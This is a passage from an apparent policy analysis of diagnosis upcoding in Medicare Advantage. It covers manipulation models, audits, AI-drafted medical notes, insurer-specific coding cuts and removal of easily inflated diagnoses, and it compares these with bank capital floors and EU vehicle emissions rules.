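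Putting a high weight on the report rewards inflation, and a low weight ignores real differences between agents. Suppose true values and gaming skill are unrelated and each has a variance of 1. The average squared error is then (1 − *β*)² + *m*²*β*⁴, where *β* is the weight on the report and *m* measures how easy manipulation is. A regulator that sets prices from data collected before anyone gamed would choose a weight of 1. If *m* is 1, that rule is no more accurate than paying everyone the same.

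If the regulator keeps re-estimating the weight on fresh data, the weight can settle at 0.68, the value the latest data justify. The best weight is lower still, at 0.59, because paying less for reports also reduces manipulation. Setting *m* at 10 makes manipulation ten times cheaper.

| Frankel and Kartik's model | Manipulation at the original cost | Manipulation at a tenth of the cost |
|---|---|---|
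| Weight after repeated re-estimation | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| Best weight | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Error at the best weight, as a share of the error if everyone is paid the same | 29 percent | 77 percent |

The second column and the last row are calculations from their formula. When manipulation is cheap, the reports lose most of their value, and a regulator who doesn't check them does best to rely on them much less. The best weight to give them falls to zero as manipulation becomes free, which agrees with Estornell and colleagues' finding about unaudited self-reports.

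The best weight is also hard to keep. With the weight set at 0.59, an estimate from fresh data would be 0.74, so each reported unit would predict more than the regulator pays for it. Payees could correctly argue that the data justify a higher price. If the regulator gave in, gaming would increase and the data would get worse.

A uniform cut differs from lowering this weight. Frankel and Kartik lower the price of each reported unit and adjust the flat amount to keep the average payment right, while CMS's 5.9 percent cut reduces both by the same percentage.

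The outcome also depends on how much payees differ in gaming skill. If every payee inflated its reports by the same amount, the regulator could subtract that amount and lose no information. AI tools might in time make payees more alike, which would partly offset the effect of easier manipulation, but for now the tools probably make payees less alike. The Peterson Health Technology Institute notes that providers without such tools tend to be smaller, more rural and independent. The model also treats a report as a number that can always go higher, whereas a diagnosis is either on the list or not. If insurers reported diabetes for every member, the code would carry no information, and subtracting an average wouldn't restore it.

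Re-estimating the rule can make its weights swing back and forth, which can be worse than settling at a poor weight. In a simulation in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an analyst predicts an outcome from three behaviors, one of which matters far more than the others. The first rule has an average squared error of 0.27 on honest data and about 3,960 once people respond to it. The analyst then refits the rule every period on that period's data. The error goes to 626, then 4,332, then 619, and after a thousand rounds it is above 11,000. The weight on the important behavior swings from 3.04 to 0.06 and back to 3.11. Once people fake that behavior, it no longer predicts the outcome, so refitting almost removes it from the rule. People then stop faking it, and it predicts the outcome again in the next round of data.

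Medicare's recalibration avoids the worst of this because CMS estimates prices from traditional Medicare, where doctors have less reason to inflate diagnoses. That protection is weakening as coding in traditional Medicare rises, and it would disappear if CMS built a risk model from insurers' data, which CMS must do before it can drop the minimum cut.

### When AI writes the record

So far *p* has been the chance that an unsupported code costs the payee money, which assumes that auditors always recognize one. Comparing the code with the record helps them do so because the record usually comes from a doctor who wrote it to treat the patient, before anyone at the insurer looked for diagnoses to report. If the same software drafts the note and suggests the code, the two will agree even if the patient doesn't have the condition.

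Suppose a patient tells the doctor about a sister's diabetes. If chart-mining software misreads the note and reports diabetes for the patient, an auditor who opens the note will see the mistake. If an AI scribe misunderstands the conversation and lists diabetes among the patient's own conditions, and the doctor signs the note, the auditor will find a valid note that supports the false code. CMS lets insurers submit up to two records per condition, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMS Doubles Down on RADV Audit Changes* (2026), and a single wrong note is enough to support a code.

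How often the record exposes unsupported codes matters more than the fall in reporting costs. Suppose the paper record exposes only one unsupported code in ten. Even if CMS audited every code and demanded triple repayment, an unsupported $3,000 code would still net an average of $2,070.

No one appears to have measured how often AI-drafted notes hide errors from auditors, and CMS's current audits can't show it. Audits for payment year 2020 cover care given in 2019, when few doctors used AI scribes. Proskauer reports that audits of payment year 2025, which cover 2024 visits, begin in April 2027. Those will probably be the first to include many AI-drafted notes. A low error rate in them could mean that coding has improved or that the notes themselves now contain the errors.

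AI-drafted notes should also reduce unfair findings, since many codes fail an audit only because a doctor forgot to write something down or sign it. But only providers with the software benefit, so among providers whose patients are equally ill, those with good software will increasingly pass audits of their records while those without it fail.

### Evidence outside the note

An auditor can still look for evidence that the payee didn't write. Treatment is the cheapest to check because a computer can search claims for it. The inspector general, for example, looks for a hospital stay to match a diagnosis of acute stroke. This check works best for conditions that nearly always need treatment. Many people with early kidney disease or mild depression receive no treatment, even though their diagnoses may be right.

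Paying for a diagnosis only if the patient was treated for it would make gaming more expensive, since payees would have to provide care to support a false code. But some would then provide care that patients don't need. An insurer that can collect $3,000 for a diagnosis would pay for a $50 prescription to support it.

Test results are harder to invent, especially when an independent laboratory holds them, but a diagnosis based on a real result can still be weak. The disputed anemia codes are often based on real blood counts. An auditor needs a clinical standard as well as the test result. Chronic kidney disease has to last at least three months, so one abnormal reading isn't enough to diagnose it.

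The best check on an AI scribe is to compare its note with a recording of the visit, as Dai and colleagues propose. Listening to a 20-minute visit takes a coder about as long as reading a complicated chart, and software could transcribe it at a much lower cost. Storing the audio securely for years and getting patients to agree to the recording are harder. A recording also can't show whether the doctor was right, and a doctor can say a diagnosis aloud so that the software records it.

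An auditor can ask the patient whether a doctor ever mentioned the condition, or have the patient examined independently. A phone call is cheap, but patients forget, and some of the highest-paying diagnoses, such as dementia, make their answers unreliable. An examination might cost several hundred dollars, and it shows the patient's current health rather than their health when the diagnosis was recorded.

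Delay weakens evidence from examining patients more than it does written records. For the 2020 audits, insurers had from April to August 2026 to submit records of care in 2019. By then some of the patients had died, and examining the others would provide little evidence of their health seven years earlier. Signed notes remain usable after such a delay, which is one reason audits rely on them.

Extrapolation makes better evidence affordable. Suppose it costs $500 per person to check test results, audio and the patient. The average overpayment in the earlier example was also $500 per person, so an auditor who could collect only for the sample would break even at best. With extrapolation, the same 200 checks cost $100,000 and support a demand for about $16.8 million. Checking 200 people in each of 550 contracts would cost $55 million a year. AHCA/NCAL's *CMS Releases Update on Medicare Advantage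 RADV Audit Plans*, a notice from the nursing home industry's association, reports federal estimates of roughly $17 billion a year in overpayments for unsupported diagnoses.

### What came of the plan to audit everyone

The 2025 plan aimed to raise the number of contracts CMS audits each year from about 60 to 550, according to Proskauer. In its announcement, CMS also said it would expand its staff of medical coders from 40 to about 2,000 and use AI to help them.

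CMS soon slowed its audits. It had given insurers three months to submit records for payment year 2019, but went back to five after complaints. RISE Health's *CMS update* reports that CMS also spaced new audits about three months apart to reduce overlap and the burden on doctors. Samples now range from 35 to 200 enrollees, depending on contract size. The backlog is still long. In January 2026, AHCA/NCAL described recoveries from the audits for 2011 to 2013 as "expected soon."

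A rough calculation shows why staffing matters. Suppose CMS samples 200 people in each of 550 contracts, each person has three paying conditions, and the insurer sends two records for each condition. At 15 minutes a record, about 90 full-time coders could read the resulting 660,000 records for one payment year in a year. But the schedule starts audits for six payment years, 2020 through 2025, within 13 months, for a total of nearly 4 million records. About 550 coders could read those in a year, while 40 would need almost 14 years. CMS can therefore clear the backlog without AI if it hires a third of the coders it announced, and smaller samples for small contracts reduce the work further.

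The AI support for coders is further behind. EY (2026) quotes CMS's January update that the agency "still plans to secure" a support tool for its coders. Crowell & Moring add that certified human coders will make any decision that could lead to repayment. In February CMS asked the public what software could accurately extract diagnoses from medical records and identify both overpayments and underpayments, which suggests it had not chosen a product.

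No published test appears to compare AI with certified coders under RADV's rules, so its accuracy there is unknown. How much work it saves also depends on which codes it reviews. Suppose it is right 95 percent of the time, for supported and unsupported codes alike. Among 2,000 randomly chosen codes, of which 100 are unsupported, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag another 95, so people would have to read 190 records instead of 2,000. If the 2,000 codes were instead chosen because they looked suspicious, and nine in ten were unsupported, it would flag 1,720, and people would still have to read most of the records. AI review therefore saves the most work in random audits, which are also the hardest for payees to predict.

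Payees can also use AI to respond to audits. Software can search thousands of pages for the two records most likely to pass, and it can draft appeals. The Peterson Health Technology Institute describes a similar pattern in prior authorization, where insurers approve care in advance and both sides now use AI. Each submission costs an insurer $40 to $50 and a provider $20 to $30, and participants in the institute's workshop saw automated exchanges multiply without lowering total cost. In Medicare Advantage, providers and patients appeal only 12 percent of prior-authorization denials, but 82 percent of those appeals succeed. If software made appeals nearly free, reviewers would have to defend many more of their decisions.

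Some commercial insurers use algorithms that compare a doctor's billing with that of similar doctors and lower the visit levels that look too high, without reviewing the medical record. This costs the insurers very little, but it can penalize a doctor whose patients are sicker. Several insurers have paused, delayed or withdrawn such policies after opposition from doctors and scrutiny by states.

### When cheaper audits keep up

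Cheaper reporting increases the number of codes but doesn't make an extrapolated audit much more expensive, because the precision of a sample hardly depends on how many codes the insurer submitted. A sample of two hundred charts can represent a contract nearly as well after its codes double, though each chart takes longer to read. An auditor who could collect only for the cases they reviewed would have to review twice as many to keep the same chance of catching each code, so the cost of a review would have to fall by half to keep total spending the same.

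Deterrence depends on the chance of an audit, the share of unsupported codes the audit can recognize, the share of the estimated overpayment that CMS bills, and the multiple of that bill the insurer must pay. Gaming stops when the product of these four numbers reaches (*g* − *c*)/*g*, which is 0.99 for the $30 code. The table assumes every contract is equally likely to be audited and gives the multiple CMS would need if it extrapolated and billed two-thirds of the overpayment.

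| Contracts audited each year | Audit recognizes 90 percent of unsupported codes | Recognizes 50 percent | Recognizes 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 550 | 15 times | 27 times | 135 times |
| All 550 | 1.6 times | 3 times | 15 times |

The fall in cost alone makes little difference to the penalty CMS needs. If codes still cost $300 to produce, the 1.6 in the second row would be 1.5. Auditing every contract cuts that penalty ninefold, which more than offsets cheaper reporting as long as the record can still expose a false code. But if AI-drafted notes reduced the share of false codes that auditors can recognize from 90 to 10 percent, CMS would need the same 15-fold penalty as when it audited 60 contracts a year. Checking some of the sampled diagnoses against laboratory results, recordings or the patients themselves could lower that penalty, but reading more notes or reading them faster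 would not.

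## Designs that combine or replace the two responses

A uniform cut lowers payments to careful payees because of what others report, and an audit depends on records that software increasingly writes. To address these problems, regulators and their advisers have proposed varying the cut by payee, using audits to set it, or changing what payment depends on so that payees have less to inflate. Each proposal requires information the regulator does not already have, and payees can find a way around each.

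### A cut for each insurer

The most direct fix is to vary the cut by insurer. Health Affairs Forefront's *Improving Medicare Advantage by Accounting for Large Differences in Upcoding Across Plans* (2025) proposes saving the same total as a uniform cut but basing each insurer's share on how intensely it codes. Insurers that code lightly would receive more than they do now, and heavier coders would make up the difference. If the extra payments to light coders used up 10 percent of the intended savings, the cuts to other insurers would have to grow by a tenth, for example from 10 percent to 11 percent.

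In the earlier example, insurer A's scores are 20 percent too high and insurer B's are right. CMS would now divide A's scores by 1.20 and leave B's alone, and both would receive the correct amount. If B copied A's coding, CMS would divide B's scores by 1.20 too, and B would gain nothing. A small insurer keeps nearly all of its gain under a uniform cut, but its own cut would remove the whole gain.

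This works only if CMS can distinguish inflated coding from actual illness. The proposal would start from MedPAC's demographic comparison, which would also give 1.20 if A's members were 20 percent sicker than their age and sex suggest.

| Payment as a multiple of the correct amount | Uniform cut | A cut for each insurer |
|---|---|---|
| A over-codes by 20 percent, B reports normally | A 1.09, B 0.91 | A 1.00, B 1.00 |
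| Both over-code by 20 percent | A 1.00, B 1.00 | A 1.00, B 1.00 |
| A's members are 20 percent sicker, both report accurately | A 0.91, B 0.91 | A 0.83, B 1.00 |

In the last row, A loses everything its members' diagnoses added to its payment. An insurer in that position would do best to enroll healthy people, an incentive that risk scores were supposed to remove.

CMS would therefore want a measure that doesn't depend on the insurer's own codes. *Coding intensity variation in Medicare Advantage* uses deaths. If a plan's members have high risk scores but die no more often than people with lower ones, the difference in scores is probably due to coding. On 2014 data, the method put average inflation at 8.4 percent, with a range of 3.4 to 12.7 percent among the eight largest insurers. Deaths are hard to misreport, but small contracts have too few for a reliable estimate. If 4 percent of members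 die in a year, a contract with 2,000 members has about 80 deaths, and chance alone could easily change that number by a tenth. A plan that is good at keeping sick people alive would also look like a heavy coder.

Delay would leave insurers some of the gain even if coding were measured perfectly. When CMS set the 2027 rates in April 2026, MedPAC's newest estimates for individual organizations covered 2024. With that three-year lag, an insurer that raised its coding by 2 points every year would stay about 6 points ahead of its own cut.

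Assigning insurers to broad tiers would take less precision than estimating a separate figure for each company. Health Affairs Forefront suggests three tiers, for insurers that code well below, near or well above the level the uniform cut assumes. ACAP, the safety-net insurers' group, has also asked policymakers to evaluate tiers. For example, insurers that code less than 5 percent above traditional Medicare could face no cut, those 5 to 15 percent above it could lose 9.1 percent, and the rest could lose 16.7 percent. Those cuts would exactly offset excess coding of 10 and 20 percent.

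| Insurer's coding above traditional Medicare | Cut | Payment as a multiple of the correct amount |
|---|---|---|
| 4 percent | none | 1.04 |
| 6 percent | 9.1 percent | 0.96 |
| 14 percent | 9.1 percent | 1.04 |
| 16 percent | 16.7 percent | 0.97 |
| 30 percent | 16.7 percent | 1.08 |

An insurer at 6 percent has an incentive to rise to 14 percent but not to 16. Insurers would learn to stop just below a threshold, and one that had crossed it might withhold real diagnoses to get back under. Above the highest threshold, each extra code still earns 83 percent of its price. More tiers would make the steps smaller but would require better estimates.

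The Health Affairs Forefront proposal would also let CMS enlarge the cut, for instance by a fifth, for insurers that code heavily and use home visits or AI to find diagnoses. Once nearly all insurers use a tool, a surcharge for using it will no longer distinguish between them, and it would be simpler to rely on the measured coding itself. The political argument for the proposal is better, because separate cuts would help the insurers that lose from the uniform one, which might break up the industry's united opposition.

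### Removing what is easy to inflate

A regulator can also stop counting information that payees can easily inflate. It then only has to decide which sources or diagnoses it no longer trusts, without estimating any one insurer's behavior.

From January 2027, CMS will stop counting diagnoses that appear only on unlinked chart-review records when it calculates risk scores. Unlike linked records, these don't name the visit that a diagnosis came from, so CMS has had to take the insurer's word that a clinician saw the patient face to face.

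Most commenters opposed adopting the proposal without exceptions, and insurers attacked it publicly (Schulte 2026, *Medicare Advantage Insurers Face New Curbs on Overcharges in Trump Plan*). CMS made one exception. When someone switches to a different Medicare Advantage company, that company may have no record of last year's visits to link to, so its unlinked reviews for that person will still count. The exception doesn't cover people who arrive from traditional Medicare or who change plans within one company. It could matter in 2027 because members of the plans that UnitedHealthcare and Humana are ending will qualify if they join a competitor.

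CMS expects to save $6.84 billion in 2027, after allowing for effects on rebates and premiums. That figure also covers a ban on diagnoses from audio-only visits, which CMS expects to have no measurable effect. MedPAC supports the rule and gets a similar figure if insurers do nothing in response, but it expects them to link most of the records. In the 2023 data, it found that 80 percent of unlinked reviews had a visit by the same patient on the same dates. CMS, by contrast, found that about 85 percent of the 88.8 million unlinked reviews matched no visit.

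The matching rules probably explain most of the difference. CMS allowed the dates to be three days apart, but it also required the same billing provider, which MedPAC did not. The saving depends on which rule CMS enforces when insurers link their records. If an insurer can attach a diagnosis to any visit on the right date, and the records it links carry an average share of the diagnoses, the saving falls by four-fifths, to about $1.4 billion. If the provider has to match, insurers will recover far fewer diagnoses by linking records. They could still submit visit records they had left out, which CMS says they should have submitted already. They have until at least the end of January 2028 to do so.

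A linked diagnosis also gives an auditor a particular visit to check, so the rule should make audits easier even if it saves little by itself. The burden will fall mostly on heavy users of chart reviews, as CMS acknowledged when it proposed the rule, according to Healthcare Dive. This makes the rule better targeted than a uniform cut.

CMS has left the larger source, home health assessments, in place. Together with chart reviews, they account for about half of the 2023 coding gap between private plans and traditional Medicare, according to a letter by Fiedler (2026) on CMS's broader rule for 2027. MedPAC has recommended since 2016 that CMS stop counting diagnoses from these assessments, and it now suggests that CMS consider dropping linked chart reviews as well. CMS has only asked for ideas. The options it raised include limits based on where a diagnosis was made or whether any care followed,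 according to the American Academy of Actuaries (2026).

Fiedler expects insurers to look for the same diagnoses elsewhere. They could pay doctors to put every condition on their own claims, or steer members toward ordinary visits where doctors would record them. These efforts would take up doctors' and patients' time and could cost more than the chart reviews they replaced. AI scribes make this substitution easy because the condition is already in the doctor's signed note. Some of the excluded diagnoses also help show who is ill, so insurers might become less willing to enroll people whose conditions no longer count.

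### What V28 removed

In the V28 risk model, CMS dropped some conditions and constrained others, giving related conditions the same payment weight, rather than excluding sources of diagnoses. These changes were well targeted, as MedPAC (2024) found that contracts with high coding overall also reported the dropped and constrained conditions more.

Diabetes shows how a constraint works. Under the old model, a complication raised the factor for diabetes from 0.105 to 0.302, worth about $2,400 a year on a base payment of $12,000. Under V28, diabetes adds the same amount with or without complications (Medical Economics, 2026). An insurer therefore no longer gains by coding a member's diabetes as complicated. But the common factor is 0.166, so the insurer gains more than before by finding a mild case nobody had recorded. It is also underpaid for members with severe diabetes, unless their other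 conditions make up for it.

MedPAC found that excess coding, measured on the codes insurers reported for 2024, was 8.8 points lower under V28 than under the old model. It is too early to know how far insurers have since adapted. The old model still determined two-thirds of payment in 2024, so insurers had good reason to keep pursuing the diagnoses that V28 dropped. V28 did not set the whole payment until 2026.

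MedPAC credits the 2014 revision of the model, which also dropped heavily coded conditions, with removing 2 to 2.5 points of excess, but by 2023 insurers had added several times as much. They would undo V28's reduction in about seven years at their 2016 to 2023 pace, or in about twelve at the 0.7 points a year that MedPAC now projects. CMS can drop more conditions, but each such revision leaves fewer in the model to distinguish sick members from healthy ones.

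### Removal first, then a cut

Under MedPAC's 2016 recommendation, CMS would first address the causes of the coding gap by excluding diagnoses from health assessments and drawing diagnoses from two years of records instead of one. It would then apply a uniform cut large enough to cover the remaining gap.

The extra year helps because doctors in traditional Medicare often leave out a chronic condition one year and record it the next. Suppose they record it in 80 percent of years, while an insurer makes sure it is recorded in 95 percent. One year of data shows a gap of 15 points. Over two years, if the omissions are random, 96 percent of patients in traditional Medicare have the diagnosis recorded at least once, compared with 99.75 percent of the insurer's members, a gap of less than 4 points. But an unsupported code would raise payment for two years instead of one.

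In the two-insurer example, suppose half of A's 20 percent excess comes from assessments and chart reviews. Once CMS stops counting them, A's scores are 10 percent too high and the average is 5 percent too high. The uniform cut falls from 9.1 to 4.8 percent. A now receives 1.05 times the correct amount and B receives 0.95, so both errors fall by nearly half.

If A then recovers all the lost diagnoses through ordinary visits, the average excess returns to 10 percent and CMS raises the cut again. Medicare's total spending stays correct, but B's payment falls back to its earlier level. The cut protects the budget when insurers get around the removals, but it doesn't protect careful insurers. So far CMS has carried out some of the removals without raising the cut.

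CMS has also considered estimating its prices from private plans' own records, so that the prices would reflect how those plans code. Fiedler doubts that this would eliminate the excess payments. Private plans would still record more diagnoses than traditional Medicare, and people with more diagnoses would cost more, so CMS would still need a coding adjustment. The excess could grow or shrink, depending on which people gain a diagnosis only when they join a private plan. The legal minimum for the adjustment would also lapse, which could make it harder for CMS to apply any cut.

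### Lowering the claim and waiting for an objection

Commercial insurers that pay doctors by the visit have tried a different combination, a targeted payment cut followed by a case-level audit only if the doctor requests one. In October 2025 Cigna began paying some level 4 and level 5 office visits at one level lower when the claim did not seem to justify the price. A doctor who disagrees can send in the medical record and ask for the difference.

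Medical societies objected that a claim can't show how hard a visit was. A 45-minute conversation about one condition qualifies for the top level, but the claim lists only one diagnosis. They also objected to the work of contesting each decision, which can cost more than the doctor would recover. If sending the record costs the practice $25, about what a prior-authorization request costs a provider, a doctor who is certain to win would still lose $5 by contesting a $20 reduction. For a $40 reduction, the chance of winning has to be above 62.5 percent. Most visits whose records support the billed level would still be paid at the lower price, and the insurer would keep the difference without having shown that the billed level was wrong.

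If software could assemble an appeal for $2, contesting a $20 reduction would be worthwhile whenever the chance of success exceeded 10 percent. Doctors would then contest nearly every reduction, including those for visits that deserved the lower price, and the insurer would have to read the records after all.

The design is also a weak deterrent. A doctor who bills level 5 for a level 4 visit and gets caught receives the level 4 price, the same as for an honest claim. And since the insurer judges each claim by its contents, a longer list of diagnoses, which AI scribes readily supply, should help the claim avoid a reduction. Nobody appears to have published how many of Cigna's reductions doctors contest or get reversed, so it's impossible to tell how many were correct.

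### Auditing by past error

Under section 275c of book five of the German Social Code, a health insurer may send only a limited share of a hospital's inpatient bills to the medical review service each quarter, and that share depends on the hospital's own record. Hospitals whose bills mostly fail review must repay the excess plus a surcharge of at least €300 but no more than 10 percent of the corrected bill.

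| Audited bills that reviewers left unchanged | Largest share of bills an insurer may audit | Surcharge on the overcharge |
|---|---|---|
| 60 percent or more | 5 percent | none |
| 40 to 60 percent | 10 percent | 25 percent |
| Under 40 percent | 15 percent | 50 percent |

A hospital that codes accurately has less paperwork the next quarter, a benefit that neither a uniform cut nor an ordinary audit provides. The insurer needs to know only how the hospital's last audits turned out, not how other hospitals would have coded its patients.

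The expected repayments are small, however. Suppose a hospital in the bottom row adds €2,000 to a bill that should have been €5,000. Half of the overcharge would be €1,000, but the ceiling limits the surcharge to €500. If the insurer picked its 15 percent of bills at random, the hospital would expect to pay back €375, including the surcharge. In the top row it would expect to pay back €100. Under the break-even model, the false code is profitable in both rows.

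The system therefore depends on insurers choosing the right bills to audit. They choose suspicious ones, which raises the real chance of detection well above 15 percent. A hospital's failure rate therefore also partly reflects how well insurers choose, and an insurer that sends only the surest errors for review helps push the hospital into a tier that allows more audits. Software that makes false bills look ordinary would weaken both the selection and the tiers based on it.

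CMS could not simply copy the quotas, because reading four times as many charts raised the extrapolated repayment in the earlier example by only about a quarter. A contract's past errors would have a larger effect if they meant that the contract had to repay a higher multiple of its overpayment.

### Random audits that set a group's cut

A payer can also use audits to calculate a uniform cut. CMS already reviews a random national sample of Medicare Advantage enrollees each year to report an error rate, but it doesn't use the result to adjust payments. If it did, it could base the cut for unsupported codes on medical records instead of a comparison with traditional Medicare.

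The method would help most with small contracts, where separate audits are too imprecise. Suppose 50 contracts have 2,000 members each and an average overpayment of $500 per member, spread as in the earlier example, and CMS samples 35 people from each. If CMS billed each contract separately at the lower end of a 90 percent interval, a typical contract would repay about $107 per member. If CMS pooled all 1,750 people into one estimate, the lower end would be about $444, and CMS would recover about four times as much money from the same charts.

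But a contract with no errors would also pay $444 per member, and one with a fiftieth of the group's members would bear only a fiftieth of the cost of its own false codes. The uniform cut has the same faults across a larger group. One remedy would be to let a contract pay for a larger sample and use its own rate instead of the group's. A careful contract with 2,000 members could save up to $888,000, more than enough to pay for several hundred reviews. As careful contracts left, the average rate among the others would rise, and more would gain by leaving. Those that remained would mostly have large errors or poor records, and safety-net plans could be among them.

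### Paying on data the payee doesn't write

Regulators could instead give less weight to the diagnoses that payees report and use information from other sources. Frankel and Kartik's model supports this, since the best weight on a report falls as manipulation gets easier. But the regulator then needs other information that predicts costs.

Patients can supply some of the data for risk adjustment. *Use of patient health survey data for risk adjustment* (2025) tested a score that combines survey answers about health with a shorter list of diagnoses. It found that this score would reduce coding incentives and modestly lessen the reward for selecting healthy patients. CMS already bases part of its payment to PACE, a program for frail older people, on a survey about limits on daily activities, such as trouble bathing or dressing. This gives PACE organizations a financial interest in who fills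 in the survey. In comments on the 2027 rates, they complained that response rates were low, especially among people with dementia, and asked CMS to let their own staff offer help with the form. CMS kept its existing limits on staff help because different practices could favor some organizations over others.

Medicare could also base part of its payments on actual spending through reinsurance, which would directly cover part of the cost of very expensive members. If it covered 60 percent of spending above $100,000, an insurer would receive $30,000 in reinsurance for a member who cost $150,000, whatever the member's diagnoses. The diagnosis factors would then have to predict only the remaining costs, so most codes would be worth less. Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy that helped fund the proposal for insurer-specific cuts, favors pairing reinsurance with a smaller risk model. CMS uses a similar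 mechanism in the individual and small-group insurance markets.

Reinsurance weakens an insurer's incentive to economize, because above the threshold the insurer pays only 40 cents of each dollar. Fiedler points out that an insurer could also agree to higher prices for its costliest patients in return for lower prices elsewhere, which would be especially easy if it owned the provider. Medicare could prevent such trades by valuing all the care at its own rates.

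The most ambitious proposal is inferred risk, in which a model estimates how sick people are from the care they use, without relying on reported diagnoses. Pearl Health's *Cracking a $50 Billion Problem* argues that this makes it "structurally impossible" to raise a score without delivering care. Its author co-wrote the original proposal, and the company has a commercial interest in the subject. The claim is roughly true, but the care can cost less than the payment it brings. Suppose a visit to a cardiologist adds 0.03 to a member's score, or $360 a year on a base of $12,000. If the visit costs $150, the insurer gains $210 by sending a healthy member.

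For this reason Fiedler thinks a pure version would probably do more harm than good. Gaming diagnoses wastes money and effort but mostly doesn't change patients' treatment, while gaming an inferred score means giving people care they don't need. Such a model could also mistake poor access for good health and pay less for people who can't get to a doctor. Fiedler is more favorable to adding a few carefully chosen services that nobody is likely to provide without cause. CMS has used certain prescription drugs this way in the individual and small-group markets, where they modestly improved predictions.

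CMS intends to try AI-inferred risk scores first in traditional Medicare, according to its *Long-term Enhanced ACO Design (LEAD) Model Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). LEAD is a ten-year program, starting in January 2027, for accountable care organizations, which are groups of doctors and hospitals that take responsibility for their patients' total spending. CMS compares that spending with a benchmark that rises with risk scores, so these groups have a reason to code heavily too. Subject to testing, AI-inferred scores would make up a third of the risk score for most patients in 2029, two-thirds in 2030 and all of it from 2031.

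LEAD also limits a group's average risk score, for most patients, to no more than 3 percent above its level in the year before the group joined. CMS needs only the group's own past scores to apply this cap, and the cap stops a sudden jump in coding whatever tool caused it. But a group that already coded heavily in 2026 keeps its high starting point, and a group whose patients become much sicker over ten years will reach the cap.

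In 2028 CMS will share the inferred scores with the groups but won't base payments on them. It plans to check the scores' accuracy, including for particular kinds of patients or providers, and whether the resulting benchmarks are stable. This trial can't test for gaming, because nobody yet gains from a higher score. The groups will also see individual patients' scores a year before payment depends on them, so they will have time to work out what raises a score. From 2029 on, CMS could look for gaming by checking whether use of the services that count most in the model grows faster among LEAD patients than among similar patients outside the program.

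## The same choice in banking, vehicle emissions, tax and publishing

Banks report how risky their loans are, carmakers report how much their cars pollute, taxpayers report their income, and scientists present their papers as worth reading. All of them gain from a favorable report, and software can now help some of them produce one. Regulators, tax agencies and journals have also had to choose between applying one rule to everyone and checking individual cases, and some have tried both.

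### Banks that calculate their own risk

A bank has to fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before depositors are affected. The capital required depends on the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more. Under the standardized approach, the rules fix a weight for each type of loan. Large banks may instead use their own models, with a supervisor's approval, to estimate how likely borrowers are to default. A lower estimate reduces the capital required, so a bank gains by reporting low risk, much as an insurer gains by reporting more illness.

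*Do Not Blame Basel* (Arnal and Lannoo, 2026) describes how the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, tested whether banks' models gave consistent results. In a study published in 2013, the committee compared how 32 large banking groups rated the same loans and securities. Because the assets were identical, any differences had to come from the banks' methods or their supervisors' practices. These differences would change a 10 percent capital ratio by less than one percentage point for 22 of the banks, but by as much as two points in either direction for outliers. The equivalent test in Medicare would be to have every insurer code the same patients.

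The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, then checked the models case by case. Its *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) covers 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks, starting in 2016. Investigators recorded more than 5,800 deficiencies and rated about 30 percent of them severe, although some arose only because national supervisors had previously read the rules differently. The ECB let the banks keep using their models, but 74 percent of its 253 decisions imposed a limitation, such as a more cautious value for a model input.

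The ECB estimated that these limitations, together with model changes it approved during the investigations, would raise the risk-weighted assets covered by the reviewed models by 12 percent, or about €275 billion. At a capital requirement of 8 percent, that is €22 billion of capital, or €110 million per investigation. The main capital ratio fell by an average of 0.71 percentage points, but by 0.51 points at the median bank, so the effect was much larger at some banks than at others. A uniform 12 percent increase would not have reflected these differences.

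Arnal and Lannoo report that the banks' results still varied materially after this work. Reviewing models one at a time can confirm that each follows the rules, but two compliant models can still produce different results for the same loans. Medicare's auditors face a similar problem, because more complete coding passes an audit and still raises payment.

The Basel Committee's uniform response is the output floor. A bank's total risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5 percent of what the standardized approach would give. In the Committee's example, the models give 76 and the standardized approach gives 140. The floor is 72.5 percent of 140, or 101.5, so the bank has to use that figure instead of 76. The EU is phasing the floor in, and the table applies its schedule to the same bank.

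| Year | Floor (percent of the standardized total) | Risk-weighted assets the bank must use | Capital at 8 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 50 | 76 | 6.1 |
| 2026 | 55 | 77 | 6.2 |
| 2027 | 60 | 84 | 6.7 |
| 2028 | 65 | 91 | 7.3 |
| 2029 | 70 | 98 | 7.8 |
| From 2030 | 72.5 | 101.5 | 8.1 |

The floor applies one percentage to every bank, but it is better designed than Medicare's coding adjustment. It doesn't affect a bank whose models already give more than 72.5 percent of the standardized total. Once the floor binds, a bank gains nothing by lowering its modeled risk further, while a Medicare Advantage insurer still keeps 94 percent of the price of each extra code. Each bank's floor also depends only on its own assets, so a cautious bank doesn't have to hold more capital when its competitors adopt more favorable models.

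The floor hurts even a bank whose loans really are unusually safe. Once the floor binds, that bank has less reason to choose the safer of two loans with the same standardized weight. A bank well above the floor can still lower its modeled risk until it reaches the floor. *Basel III output floor set to bind 24% of banks*, an older report in the trade publication Risk.net, estimated that the floor would constrain almost a quarter of banks by 2028, up from 6 percent at the end of 2021.

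Like the coding adjustment, the floor gives the whole industry one number to lobby against. In 2026 the European Commission asked in a public consultation whether it should change the 72.5 percent. The European Banking Federation wants to keep the temporary exceptions, some of which run to 2032, and would also accept a lower percentage. Arnal and Lannoo argue that much of the complaint is about losing a margin that some banks had come to rely on. The UK published its final Basel rules in January 2026, and most of them take effect in January 2027, two years behind the original schedule according to Eurofi (2026), a European financial policy forum. US regulators proposed in March 2026 to stop the largest banks from using most of their own models for credit and operational risk. The proposal resembles CMS's decision to drop easily inflated diagnoses from V28, since it would remove estimates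 that banks can shade.

The ECB finished its review before generative AI was widely available, so the review doesn't show what AI has changed. Software could plausibly let a bank try thousands of versions of a model and submit the one with the lowest estimated risk that still satisfies the inspectors. That would make reviews harder but would not weaken the floor, because the bank doesn't choose the standardized weights.

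### Plug-in hybrids and Volkswagen

In the EU, a carmaker has to keep the average carbon dioxide emissions of its new cars below a target. If it misses the target, it owes €95 per new car sold for each gram per kilometer of excess. The emissions figures come from laboratory tests. A plug-in hybrid can run on its engine or on a battery charged from the grid, so its official figure also depends on the utility factor, the share of driving that the rules assume is electric.

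Suppose a plug-in hybrid burns 7 liters per 100 kilometers on its engine and nothing on its battery. With a utility factor of 80 percent, its official consumption is 1.4 liters. If its drivers cover only 30 percent of their distance on electricity, it burns 4.9 liters.

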